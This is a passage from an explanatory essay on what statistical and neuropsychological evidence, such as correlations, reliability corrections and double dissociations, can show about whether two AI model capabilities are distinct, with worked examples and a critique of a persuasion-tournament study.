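# What it takes to show that two AI capabilities are distinct

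## What it means to say that two capabilities are distinct

Developers, universities and government institutes test artificial intelligence (AI) models on many kinds of task, from writing software to persuading people. When the models that do best on one kind of task are not the ones that do best on another, researchers often conclude that the two abilities are distinct, or that they "dissociate", a term from the study of brain injury. Safety decisions can depend on that conclusion. If two abilities are closely correlated across models, a laboratory can measure one and skip the other. A related question is whether training a model to be better or worse at one ability will also change the other.

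Sakhawat and Sadab (2026), in *AREG*, conclude that persuading and resisting persuasion are "empirically dissociated" abilities in language models and, in an appendix, that they are "independent latent variables". They had eight models play a game in which one model, cast as a friendly fundraiser or salesperson, tries to talk another out of a $100 lottery prize. Every model played every other in both roles, for 280 games in all, and earned separate chess-style ratings for persuading and resisting. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting and fifth at persuading. Across the eight models, the two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.33 (p = 0.42).

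Calling two capabilities "distinct" can mean at least five things. Independence is a much stronger claim than dissociation, and there are weaker meanings too. Evidence for one meaning may not support another. Telling them apart requires a definition of capability and a few statistical ideas.

### Capabilities and scores

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, report a definition from philosophy under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task whenever it "tried". Trying in this sense need not involve any intention. A model asked "what is 18 + 25?" counts as trying to add if its answer changes when one of the numbers changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A model instructed to reply "43" to everything would get this sum right but fail that check, because its answer would not change with the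 numbers.

The definition separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model may have an ability but not show it because it refuses the task or misreads the instructions. Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise.

Evaluators observe only performance, so a test score is a noisy sign of the ability behind it. Some of the noise comes from wording. *MEMO* (2026) describes five versions of the instructions for Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, with identical rules but different styles, such as a gladiator theme or a spy's briefing. The change in style alone reshuffled the ranking of the models. Randomness in a model's output adds more noise, which a single pass rate can hide. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten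 tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine of the tasks at least once but none of them all four times. Their pass rates can be equal, even though the first model has a clear limit to what it can do and the second can do nearly every task, but unreliably.

A model that fails a task 128 times out of 128 could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, according to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). The rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

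### Five invented models

Suppose five models take two tests, one of finding bugs in software and one of fixing them. Each test has 100 tasks, and each model takes each test twice, with new tasks the second time. The numbers are made up and unusually tidy to make the arithmetic easy to check.

| Model | Finding, run 1 | Finding, run 2 | Fixing, run 1 | Fixing, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
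| B | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The models average 60 on finding bugs and 30 on fixing them, but this gap doesn't show that the abilities are distinct, because it depends on how hard the test-makers made each set of tasks. Awarding two points for every fixed bug would close it without changing the models. Similarly, in *AREG*'s game, all eight models had higher ratings for resisting than for persuading, by 216 points on average. Victims kept about four-fifths of their money, so the rules and roles favored them. A more gullible victim or a longer conversation would probably have shrunk the gap. Whether good persuaders are also good resisters depends on how the models rank on each ability, which the averages don't show.

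Correlation is relevant to whether two capabilities are distinct. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1, where the points lie exactly on a falling line, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where they lie exactly on a rising line. For the first runs of finding and fixing, we multiply each model's difference from the average on one test by its difference from the average on the other, then add up the products to get 600. The largest total that scores with this much spread could produce is 1,000, so the correlation is 0.6.

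A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' places, from first to fifth, instead of their scores. Here it is also 0.6, but the two measures can differ. If model D had fixed 90 bugs in the first run instead of 50, its place would be the same, so the rank correlation would stay at 0.6, but the ordinary correlation would drop to 0.51.

With only five models, a correlation of 0.6 might be luck. If finding and fixing were unrelated, all 120 possible orders of the five models on the fixing test would be equally likely. In 42 of those orders, the rank correlation would be at least as far from zero as 0.6. That share, 42 out of 120 or 0.35, is the p-value. It is far above 0.05, the level below which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant.

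But the true correlation can be strong even when the measured one is nonsignificant, as a confidence interval shows. A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a method which, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For model A's 40 bugs out of 100, it runs from roughly 30 to 50. For a correlation of 0.6 among five models, the standard approximation gives −0.60 to 0.97, so the abilities in the table could work against each other or be nearly the same. Sakhawat and Sadab treat their p-value of 0.42 as confirmation that persuasion and resistance are independent, but eight models are too few to rule out a strong correlation.

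Noise also pulls correlations toward zero. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that is not noise, from 0 to 1. A common way to estimate it is to correlate two runs of the same test, which gives 0.8 for the finding test and 0.7 for the fixing test. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games that language models play against one another, instead ranks the models on two random halves of the games' episodes and correlates the rankings. It then applies a formula that adjusts for a half-length test being noisier than a full one. By that formula, averaging the two runs of the finding test would raise its reliability from 0.8 to 0.89.

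With the reliabilities in hand, one can estimate what the correlation would have been without noise. The method, which Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, set out, is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.80

Correcting a correlation for measurement error gives a disattenuated correlation, whose accuracy depends on the reliability estimates used. Estimating reliability by repeating a test, for example, captures different noise from comparing two graders. The correction can also produce values above 1, which are impossible for a correlation.

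A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that statisticians posit to explain why several scores correlate. The five models may differ in a single underlying debugging skill. If that skill correlated at 0.8 with finding scores and at 0.75 with fixing scores, and nothing else linked the tests, the two sets of scores would correlate at 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Two separate skills that correlate at 0.8 could also produce 0.6, because noise in each test lowers the correlation between the scores. One correlation between two tests is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right.

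Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing such a quantity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three views. On the first, the quantity must exist in the test-taker and cause the scores. On the second, a term like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to other abilities and to tests. The third is mostly about whether the evidence justifies how people interpret and use the scores. Freiesleben prefers the network view for language models because it does not require showing that "reasoning" exists as a part inside the model.

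### Five readings of "distinct"

In the least demanding sense, two capabilities are distinct if they have different definitions. Finding a bug and fixing one are distinct in this sense, as are persuading and resisting persuasion. Establishing this takes no experiment, but it settles little, because things with different definitions can still coincide in fact. For example, a polygon always has as many corners as sides. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters make the same distinction for questionnaires in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*. Researchers suppose that two constructs are conceptually distinct, and then have to find out whether they are empirically distinct.

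A second reading is that the two sets of scores correlate below 1. Taken literally, this shows almost nothing, because it is almost always true even when both sets measure the same ability. The two runs of the finding test, for example, correlate at only 0.8. The reading becomes useful once it refers to the correlation after correction for noise. Psychologists use the term "discriminant validity" for evidence that two measures do not measure the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho define it as a corrected correlation low enough to regard the measures as measuring different things, and they deliberately set no universal cutoff. In the invented table the corrected correlation is 0.80, but dividing the upper end of the confidence interval by the same correction gives a value above 1, so the results from five models cannot rule out a single ability.

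This is the reading that matters to a laboratory hoping to drop one of two safety tests. One test can replace the other only if the correlation is close to 1 among the models the laboratory cares about. Even a true correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variation in one ability unexplained by the other, so the remaining test could miss a dangerous model.

Some researchers use a much stronger standard, under which two capabilities are distinct only if their scores are nearly uncorrelated. Rönkkö and Cho found both standards in use when they reviewed articles from 2013 to 2016 in three journals of organizational research. Most authors used the term "discriminant validity" without defining it. Some then showed that a correlation differed significantly from one, and others showed that it did not differ significantly from zero. Rönkkö and Cho reject the zero standard because almost no two constructs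 that interest researchers are completely unrelated.

Two capabilities can be distinct without being independent. Taller adults tend to be heavier, and the correlation is strong, but height and weight are different quantities. They also respond to different causes. *Mean body weight, height, and body mass index, United States 1960-2002* (2004) reports that the average weight of US adults rose by more than 24 pounds over that period, while average height rose much less. Freiesleben points out that in the leading theory of human cognitive abilities, psychologists expect capabilities to correlate, and a general factor represents what they share. A strong correlation between two abilities of AI models would therefore not show that they are the same, though a weak one would be a notable finding.

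The example of weight points to a fourth reading, that each ability can change without the other. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, makes this the criterion for separate parts of a mental process. One manipulation must affect process A but not B, and another must affect B but not A. In one experiment Sternberg describes, six people responded to letters and digits on a screen. The side where the character appeared determined which hand to use, and whether it was a letter or a digit determined whether to respond at all. An awkward pairing of sides with hands delayed the brain's choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and its decision whether to respond by about 3. Making the letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5.

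Sternberg is cautious about interpreting even effects as small as 2.5 or 3 milliseconds. With six participants, the confidence interval around the 2.5-millisecond effect extends to 15 milliseconds. A nonsignificant result may reflect only noisy data, so a claim that something did not change needs its own evidence.

This reading matters most to a developer planning a training change, but correlations across a set of models do not establish it. They describe how existing models differ from one another, whereas the developer wants to know what happens within one model when training alters it. Sakhawat and Sadab draw a conclusion about training from differences between models when they warn that training aimed at persuasion or at resistance may neglect the other ability. They may well be right, but they retrained no model, so their tournament is at most a reason to test the claim by retraining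 one.

The most ambitious reading is that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms inside the model. Researchers can look for these by tracing which internal components produce a given behavior. Freiesleben judges the results so far to be fragmentary, because they cover narrow matters, such as adding numbers or handling facts about Paris, and do not extend to anything as broad as reasoning. Ratings from a game cannot show whether the mechanisms differ, whatever the results. A developer with more data and computing power may improve two separate mechanisms at once, and the scores for the two abilities would then correlate strongly across many developers.

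## Double dissociation as evidence for separate abilities

Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists have treated double dissociation as especially good evidence that two abilities are separate. In a double dissociation, one patient with a brain injury does badly on task A but not on task B, while another does badly on B but not on A. Applying this method to AI models takes more than comparing rankings.

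### Where the criterion comes from

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Teuber asked whether those lobes serve vision in particular. He thought it would not be enough to show that the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, because sight might be more vulnerable than touch to the same damage. He called this possibility "a case of hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". Better evidence would be a second kind of injury, elsewhere in the brain, that impaired touch and spared sight.

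Karl Lashley's experiments on rats gave Teuber a reason to be careful. Lashley had found that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while its habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half the cortex. The complex maze was just more sensitive to the amount of damage, but the two mazes could seem to depend on different brain regions.

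A double dissociation can count against a theory that fits a single dissociation, as two patients with memory problems show. In the 1960s, the leading theory was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient known as HM fit this theory. After surgery on the temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. After hearing two digits, KF could repeat only the first, yet KF learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. If short-term memory were the only route into long-term memory, KF should have failed to learn the word pairs too. Psychologists came to favor theories with a second route.

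Teuber's definition required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Davies notes that cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they were interested in the components of the mind, not their location in the brain. Their version is easier to apply to AI models because it requires only test scores.

### Why a single dissociation is not enough

Suppose that finding and fixing bugs both depend on one debugging skill, which runs from 0 to 100. A model completes every task whose difficulty is no higher than its skill. The 50 finding tasks have difficulties from 1 to 50, and the 50 fixing tasks have difficulties from 51 to 100. A model with a skill of 100 completes them all. If an update lowers its skill to 80, it still finds all 50 bugs but fixes only 30. The update weakened the one skill behind both kinds of task, but only the fixing tasks were hard enough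 to reveal the loss, so it looks as if the update damaged fixing and spared finding.

Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare it to running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running puts more strain on the same legs and lungs.

A double dissociation overcomes this objection. In the invented case, no level of skill would result in a model fixing 50 bugs but finding only 30. More generally, if extra skill never lowers either score, the model with more skill cannot do worse on either task. So if one model is better at finding bugs and the other is better at fixing them, they must differ in something besides that skill.

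A double dissociation requires comparing the two models with each other on each task. Shallice showed that comparing each model's own two scores is not enough. For example, performance on task A might hold up under mild damage but collapse under severe damage, while performance on task B declines steadily. A mildly damaged model might then score 95 on A and 75 on B, and a severely damaged one 20 on A and 40 on B. The first model does better on A than on B, and the second does better on B than on A, but the first outscores the second on both tasks, and the amount of damage alone explains all four scores.

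*Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) summarizes a 1988 book that also graded dissociations by how impaired the patient is. In a classical dissociation, the patient does badly on one task and normally on the other. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal but one is much worse. A trend dissociation is a smaller gap between two impaired scores. Shallice recommends relying on classical and strong dissociations to reduce the risk of artefacts. Differences between patients that existed before the injury can also cause artefacts. But Davies points out that two classical dissociations can still fail to produce a significant crossing between the patients, and concludes that the crossing matters more than whether the better scores are normal. This helps when studying AI models, which have no obvious normal range.

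### What the inference assumes

The step from a double dissociation to separate abilities rests on three premises:

1. The two models differ reliably on both tasks, in opposite directions.
2. The tasks differ only in the abilities at issue.
3. No single underlying variable could produce the pattern.

The first premise may be false because of noise, since a crossing can disappear when the tests are repeated. Both differences need to replicate, and a large gap on one task does not make up for a doubtful gap on the other.

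Finding tasks that differ only in the abilities at issue is harder. Suppose the test of finding bugs asks for a line number, while the test of fixing them requires the model to edit files with a software tool. One model repairs code well but keeps misusing the tool, so it scores low on fixing. Another handles the tool well but answers in full sentences where the finding test accepts only a number, so it scores low on finding. Their scores cross, and would cross again if the tests were rerun, but because of the test formats rather than any difference in debugging ability. To check for this, researchers can change the format while keeping the ability the same and see whether the scores still cross.

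The third premise is the most theoretical. A crossing rules out a single shared skill only if having more of that skill never lowers a score, and a single process can also produce a double dissociation in other ways.

Even if all three premises hold, a double dissociation does not show that two abilities are independent. Davies explains that two tasks may share most of their components and still dissociate, because each also uses something that the other does not. For example, finding and fixing could both require reading code, with fixing also requiring writing it and finding also requiring searching long files thoroughly.

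Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz, another psychologist, later wrote that the inference falls short of logical proof but is valuable as "a pragmatic argument". Davies agrees, and describes the reasoning as inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science. On this view, a double dissociation is evidence for separate abilities if they explain the scores better than the available alternatives do. KF's case was persuasive because a specific rival theory had predicted the opposite.

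### Testing the gap between two scores

To claim even a single dissociation, researchers need to show that a patient's two scores differ by more than usual. It isn't enough for one score to be significantly below normal and the other not, because two nearly equal scores can fall on either side of the cutoff.

Suppose 20 healthy people average 60 on each of two tests, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. A patient scores 41 on test A and 44 on test B. To check for an impairment, we subtract the healthy average from each of the patient's scores and divide by the standard deviation times √(1 + 1/20), where the square root allows for the small size of the control group. This gives −1.85 for A and −1.56 for B. The conventional cutoff is −1.73, so the patient counts as impaired on A but not on B, although the scores are only three points apart.

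The psychologist John Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite added a requirement. The gap between the patient's scores must itself be unusual compared with the gaps among healthy people. How much those gaps vary depends on the correlation between the tests. If it is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gaps is

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) ≈ 6.3

Dividing the patient's 3-point gap by 6.3 × √(1 + 1/20) gives 0.46. Healthy people would show a gap at least that large about 65% of the time, so there is no evidence of a dissociation. A second patient scores 41 on A and 60 on B, a gap of 19 points. The same calculation gives 2.93, with a p-value of about 0.009, so this patient meets the criteria for a classical dissociation. For a strong dissociation, both scores must be impaired and the gap must still be unusual. When two tests use different scales, researchers first convert the scores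 to standard deviations from the healthy average, and Crawford and Garthwaite's full method allows for the uncertainty this adds.

If the tests had correlated at only 0.2 among healthy people, the second patient's 19-point gap would have had a p-value of about 0.16, because large gaps would then be common in healthy people. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, argue that neuropsychologists had paid too little attention to the correlation between tests. A dissociation is interesting because it is an unusual relationship between two scores, and judging what is unusual requires knowing how the scores normally correlate.

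In simulations of classical dissociations, the shortcut misclassified many healthy people, while testing the gap between a person's scores made such errors rare. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, extended this work to strong dissociations and again found low error rates for healthy people. The stricter test can change how real cases are interpreted. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* studied people with lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces. Two of them performed normally on tests with houses, cars and other objects, which might have counted as a dissociation under the shortcut. The study also compared their gaps with those of healthy people, and overall it reports an association between the two abilities and no dissociation.

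*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes keeping only the test of the gap, arguing that nothing else is logically necessary. Dropping the other requirements also makes real dissociations easier to detect, though they remain easy to miss. The *singcar vignette*, a guide to software for these tests, warns that single-case studies cannot control the rate of false negatives. A larger control group makes the estimate of normal performance more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of patients beyond one.

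### From patients to models

The closest equivalent to a brain-injured patient is a model that researchers have deliberately altered. Comparing different companies' products is a much looser analogy.

| In neuropsychology | With one altered model | With different products |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The model after the change | One product |
| Injury | Removing a component, or further training | None; the products differ in many ways at once |
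| Healthy controls | Versions of the model with comparable changes aimed at neither ability | The other products tested |
| Ability before the injury | The original model's scores | No equivalent |

In some ways, altered models are better subjects than patients. Doctors rarely have test scores from before an injury, whereas a developer can test the original model repeatedly. The developer can also repeat the same change in a fresh copy, which helps with the problem of having only one patient. Researchers have begun to do such experiments. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) silences parts of models and records the language errors that follow. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tries to induce and reverse such errors by adjusting a model's internal activity. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) treats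 the absence of a component that a model never had as the injury.

Researchers need controls that change the model by a similar amount but target neither ability, such as removing randomly chosen components or training on unrelated text. Rerunning the original model shows how much its scores vary from noise, but not how far they drift apart after any change at all. If the untargeted changes also lower fixing scores by 20 points and leave finding scores alone, the same result from the targeted change can't be attributed to what it targeted. The control models' scores must also have room to vary. Bates and colleagues warn that healthy people who hardly ever make a mistake reveal almost nothing about how scores on two tests change when performance drops, and the same would be true of models that score near 100%.

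A double dissociation between two commercial AI models is weaker evidence for separate abilities than one between two patients. Neuropsychologists assume that healthy minds share the same basic organization and that an injury removes components without adding new ones. Davies lists both assumptions as part of the method, and they let researchers treat the patients HM and KF as two damaged versions of one system. Two commercial models may differ in size, design, training data and safety training, and neither is a damaged version of the other. If one is better at finding bugs and the other at fixing them, their developers may have chosen different training exercises. The result would still be evidence against the idea that a single scale of overall quality explains every difference between products. But, like a correlation across models, it would not show what training does within one model.

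### How often two models trade places

Sakhawat and Sadab's tournament compared eight products, and the best product at each ability ranked fifth at the other. How surprising this is depends on how often such a reversal would occur if the two abilities were closely related.

There is a simple formula for a pair of models drawn at random. If scores on two tests follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation r, the chance that the tests put the two models in opposite orders is

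arccos(r) / π

The formula follows from geometry. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's gives a difference on each test, and these two differences also correlate at r. One can draw them as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The models trade places when one difference is positive and the other is negative, which happens when the arrow points into either of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines. The wedges' share of the full circle is that angle divided by 180 degrees. For a correlation of 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees, so the chance is about 14%.

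Eight models form 28 pairs. The table gives the average number of pairs that should swap order between the two tests. The last column gives the approximate chance, on the same assumptions, that the best model on one test ranks fifth or lower on the other.

| Correlation | Chance that a pair trades places | Expected pairs out of 28 | Chance that the best comes fifth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 | 50% |
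| 0.5 | 33% | 9.3 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5.7 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 4.0 | 2% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, about four pairs of models would swap order between the two tests. A researcher who looks for such a pair will nearly always find one, so finding it is very weak evidence that the abilities are separate. It is somewhat more informative if the top model on one test places fifth or lower on the other, because at least four models must overtake it. That would be surprising at a correlation of 0.9, but it would happen about a fifth of the time at 0.5, so it does little to distinguish a moderate correlation from none. Each test also has its own top model, which raises the chance that at least one of them drops this far.

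Noise makes it even more common for two models to rank in opposite orders on the two tests. In the invented table of five models, the finding test had a reliability of 0.8 and the fixing test 0.7. If both tests measured the same ability, their scores would correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, and among eight models, between six and seven pairs would rank in opposite orders on average.

The formula also gives the share of people who should be above average on one test and below average on another, which can be checked against data from real patients. Bates and colleagues compared four pairs of tests given to stroke patients and others with brain damage.

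| Pair of tests | Correlation | Patients | Expected on opposite sides of average | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects and naming actions | 0.84 | 157 | 29 | 20 |
| Two tests of attention to one side of space | 0.60 | 146 | 43 | 39 |
| Repeating and understanding sentences | 0.35 | 130 | 50 | 46 |
| Attention to surroundings and to one's own body | 0.21 | 145 | 63 | 62 |

The numbers expected from the formula are close to the observed ones for three of the pairs. For naming objects and actions, the formula predicts too many, perhaps partly because the patients' scores were not exactly normally distributed. This is also the pair for which researchers had reported double dissociations in several languages. Of the 157 patients, 20 were above average on one kind of naming and below average on the other. But none was at least one standard deviation above average on one and at least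 one below on the other. About nine patients would have met this stricter standard if the two abilities were unrelated.

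## How one underlying ability can produce a double dissociation

Suppose an AI agent gets a set amount of computation for each program it checks, so the more it uses to find bugs, the less it has left to fix them. Two copies of the agent that divide this computation differently would produce a double dissociation, because one would find more bugs and the other would fix more. Retesting would give the same result, even though the two copies have the same abilities.

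Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stronger test, reversed association, and returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Other critics damaged small neural networks and found opposite deficits in two tasks, even though the networks had no separate parts for them.

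### Reversed association

A reversed association requires one pair of models in which each model beats the other on one of the two tasks, and another pair in which one model beats the other on both. The pairs can share a model, so three models are enough.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain what this rules out. Suppose one variable determines both scores, and each score moves in only one direction as the variable increases. Then, ties aside, there are two possibilities:

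- If both scores move in the same direction, every pair of models ranks in the same order on both tasks.
- If one score rises while the other falls, every pair ranks in opposite orders.

Neither possibility can explain a group of models that contains both kinds of pair, so the models must differ in at least two ways. The agents with a fixed budget could never produce a reversed association, because an agent that found more bugs would always fix fewer. A double dissociation alone rules out a single skill that never lowers either score, but it cannot rule out a difference in how agents divide a budget.

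Noise can produce a reversed association too. In the first run of the invented debugging tests, model B beat model A on both tests, while model C found more bugs than B but fixed fewer. Those three models form a reversed association. The differences between B and C flipped in the second run, when B found more bugs than C but fixed fewer.

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association can occur only if the underlying processes are functionally independent, meaning that neither determines the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disprove this with a counterexample. The score on one task is p₁ + p₂, so it rises with each process, but the second process depends entirely on the first because p₂ = −p₁². The score is therefore p₁ − p₁², which is 0.16 when p₁ is 0.2, 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5, and 0.09 when p₁ is 0.9. If the score on the other task is p₁, both scores rise until p₁ reaches 0.5, and then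 the first falls while the second keeps rising.

Something similar could happen if more training steadily added to a model's knowledge but also made it refuse more questions. Its score on a test that counts refusals as failures might rise and then fall, while its score on a test where it never refuses keeps rising. Someone who concluded from this reversed association that the scores depend on more than one thing would be right, because knowledge and refusal are different. But the association would not show that this kind of training can change one without the other.

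### One network, damaged in two places

Two patients with reading problems show a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. CAV could read 55% of abstract words, including "applause" and "evidence", but only 36% of concrete ones, and failed on "milk" and "tree". One natural explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

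*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports opposite deficits of this kind in a neural network with no separate components for concrete and abstract words. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes the design. The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". It converted a word's letters into a pattern across 98 features of meaning, then converted that pattern into sounds. Concrete words averaged 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7.

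The network worked out a word's meaning in two stages. Connections from the letters produced a rough version, and then a loop of clean-up units refined it. Every word used both stages. According to Davies, removing 20% of the connections leading from the letters severely impaired the reading of abstract words but affected concrete words less. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Concrete words have more features, and those features tend to occur together, so the network had learned to rely more on the clean-up loop for them, while abstract words depended more on an accurate rough version.

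Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two damaged places contribute to reading both kinds of word, but to different degrees, so the only disagreement is about whether to call them "modules". This seems right. The double dissociation indicates that reading depends on more than one process, but not that each kind of word has its own process. Likewise, if one AI model is better at finding bugs and another is better at fixing them, the cause might be two processes that both tasks use, such as remembering a long file and planning several steps ahead.

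A more recent simulation is harder to answer in this way. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) used a simpler network with no clean-up units, in which letters connect directly to features of meaning and the features connect to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to one set of connections could therefore produce opposite deficits. Damage to the connections among features impaired only concrete words.

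But Malharin and colleagues used a lenient criterion. They counted a network as impaired on concrete words if its error was even slightly larger for those words than for abstract ones. This compares each network's own two scores, which Shallice had shown to be insufficient, and does not test whether the gap is unusually large. Some of their opposite deficits might not pass the stricter tests that neuropsychologists now use for patients.

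### Random damage and selected cases

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that double dissociations can be extreme results of ordinary random variation. They trained a network to form plural nouns and past-tense verbs, then made 1,065 damaged copies of it, each missing a random 3% of its connections. The effects varied widely. Some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse.

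The small number of irregular nouns probably made extreme results more common. There were only 26, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right. Juola and Plunkett measured performance relative to the undamaged network, so a single noun changed the score by five percentage points.

Juola and Plunkett compare their results to the cases a neurologist sees in an emergency ward. Most patients with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of symptoms, and journals report the exceptions. Testing those patients again would not show whether their pattern of symptoms arose by chance, because the effects of a random injury may be stable. A damaged network of this kind makes the same mistakes every time. To find out whether a kind of damage reliably affects one task, researchers have to repeat the damage, not just the test. For an AI model, that means repeating the training change with different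 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training.

A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies describes, shows how much the selection of cases matters. They made 13,720 damaged copies of a similar network, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. Under their strictest definition of a dissociation, a network had to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one task and no more than 50% on the other. By that definition, 126 networks kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one did the reverse.

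That network forms a double dissociation with each of the other 126. The 13,720 networks make about 94 million pairs, so a randomly chosen pair has about a 1.3 in a million chance of showing a double dissociation. Two patients picked in advance would therefore be very unlikely to show one in this way, but a researcher who searched all 13,720 networks would be certain to find one. To judge a reported double dissociation, readers need to know how many cases the researchers searched.

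Davies uses the figure of 1.3 in a million to show how a double dissociation can be evidence without being proof. By Bayes' theorem, a double dissociation changes the odds between two theories according to how probable each theory makes it. If a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs would produce such pairs 13 times in a million, then finding a double dissociation in a randomly chosen pair would multiply the odds in favor of separate routes by ten. If other evidence had put those odds at 1 to 100, they would rise only to 1 to 10, and a single route would still be more likely.

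One pattern was 126 times as common as the other, which is another clue. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that damaging a network with two routes should produce a more even balance. A researcher who damages an AI model many times can therefore learn more from all the results than from the two most extreme ones.

Bullinaria argues instead that many simulated double dissociations occur only because the networks are small. In a small network, one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. Avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times as many internal units as the task requires. With enough units, the double dissociations in Bullinaria's simulations of regular and irregular items became single ones, with the regular items more resistant to damage. Bullinaria and Chater (1996) likewise object that double dissociations in distributed networks typically do not "scale up". If this holds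 for language models, which can have billions of connections, random damage should rarely produce a double dissociation in them.

A large network without modules can still produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria also reports a strong one between irregular items that were common in training and regular items that were rare. Frequency and regularity both protect items from damage, but to different degrees, so which task is impaired more can depend on the kind and amount of damage. In AI models, too, a change may impair a task that was rare in training but not a more common one, even if the model performs both in the same way.

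### Circularity and the best explanation

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argue that the method is circular. A study of AI models could easily become circular. A researcher who already believes that finding and fixing bugs are separate abilities might exclude models that are bad at both as too weak to be informative, and models that are good at both as too strong. The remaining models would mostly be good at one and bad at the other, and they would seem to confirm the belief only because the researcher had used it to choose them. One remedy is to set the rules for excluding models before seeing any scores.

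Davies, who draws on the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, treats the double dissociation method as an inference to the best explanation and denies that it ever relied on a special rule of logic. Its conclusions therefore depend on which explanations are available. When psychologists drew theories as boxes joined by arrows, separate boxes were often the only explanation they had. Simulated networks provided others. Davies thinks this is the main contribution of the simulations, and that they do not discredit the method.

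A double dissociation can also occur in a system that has separate parts, but not the ones one would infer from the scores. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal what its modules are.

Alternative explanations can also be circular. According to one theory of reading, damage to a person's knowledge of word meanings should make irregular words such as "pint" hard to read aloud. Yet some patients with such damage read them normally. Defenders of the theory proposed that these patients had depended less on meaning before they became ill. Coltheart called this circular, because there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read before the damage. When researchers alter an AI model, they can often settle whether a similar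 explanation is correct by testing the original model.

### Differences that depend on the scale

In 1978, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out another way one underlying change can look like two. For example, an update might lower a model's score for fixing bugs from 50% to 33%, and its score for finding them from 98% to 96%. If each test has 100 tasks, the two-point drop could easily be due to chance, so the developer might report that the update harmed the model's ability to fix bugs but not its ability to find them.

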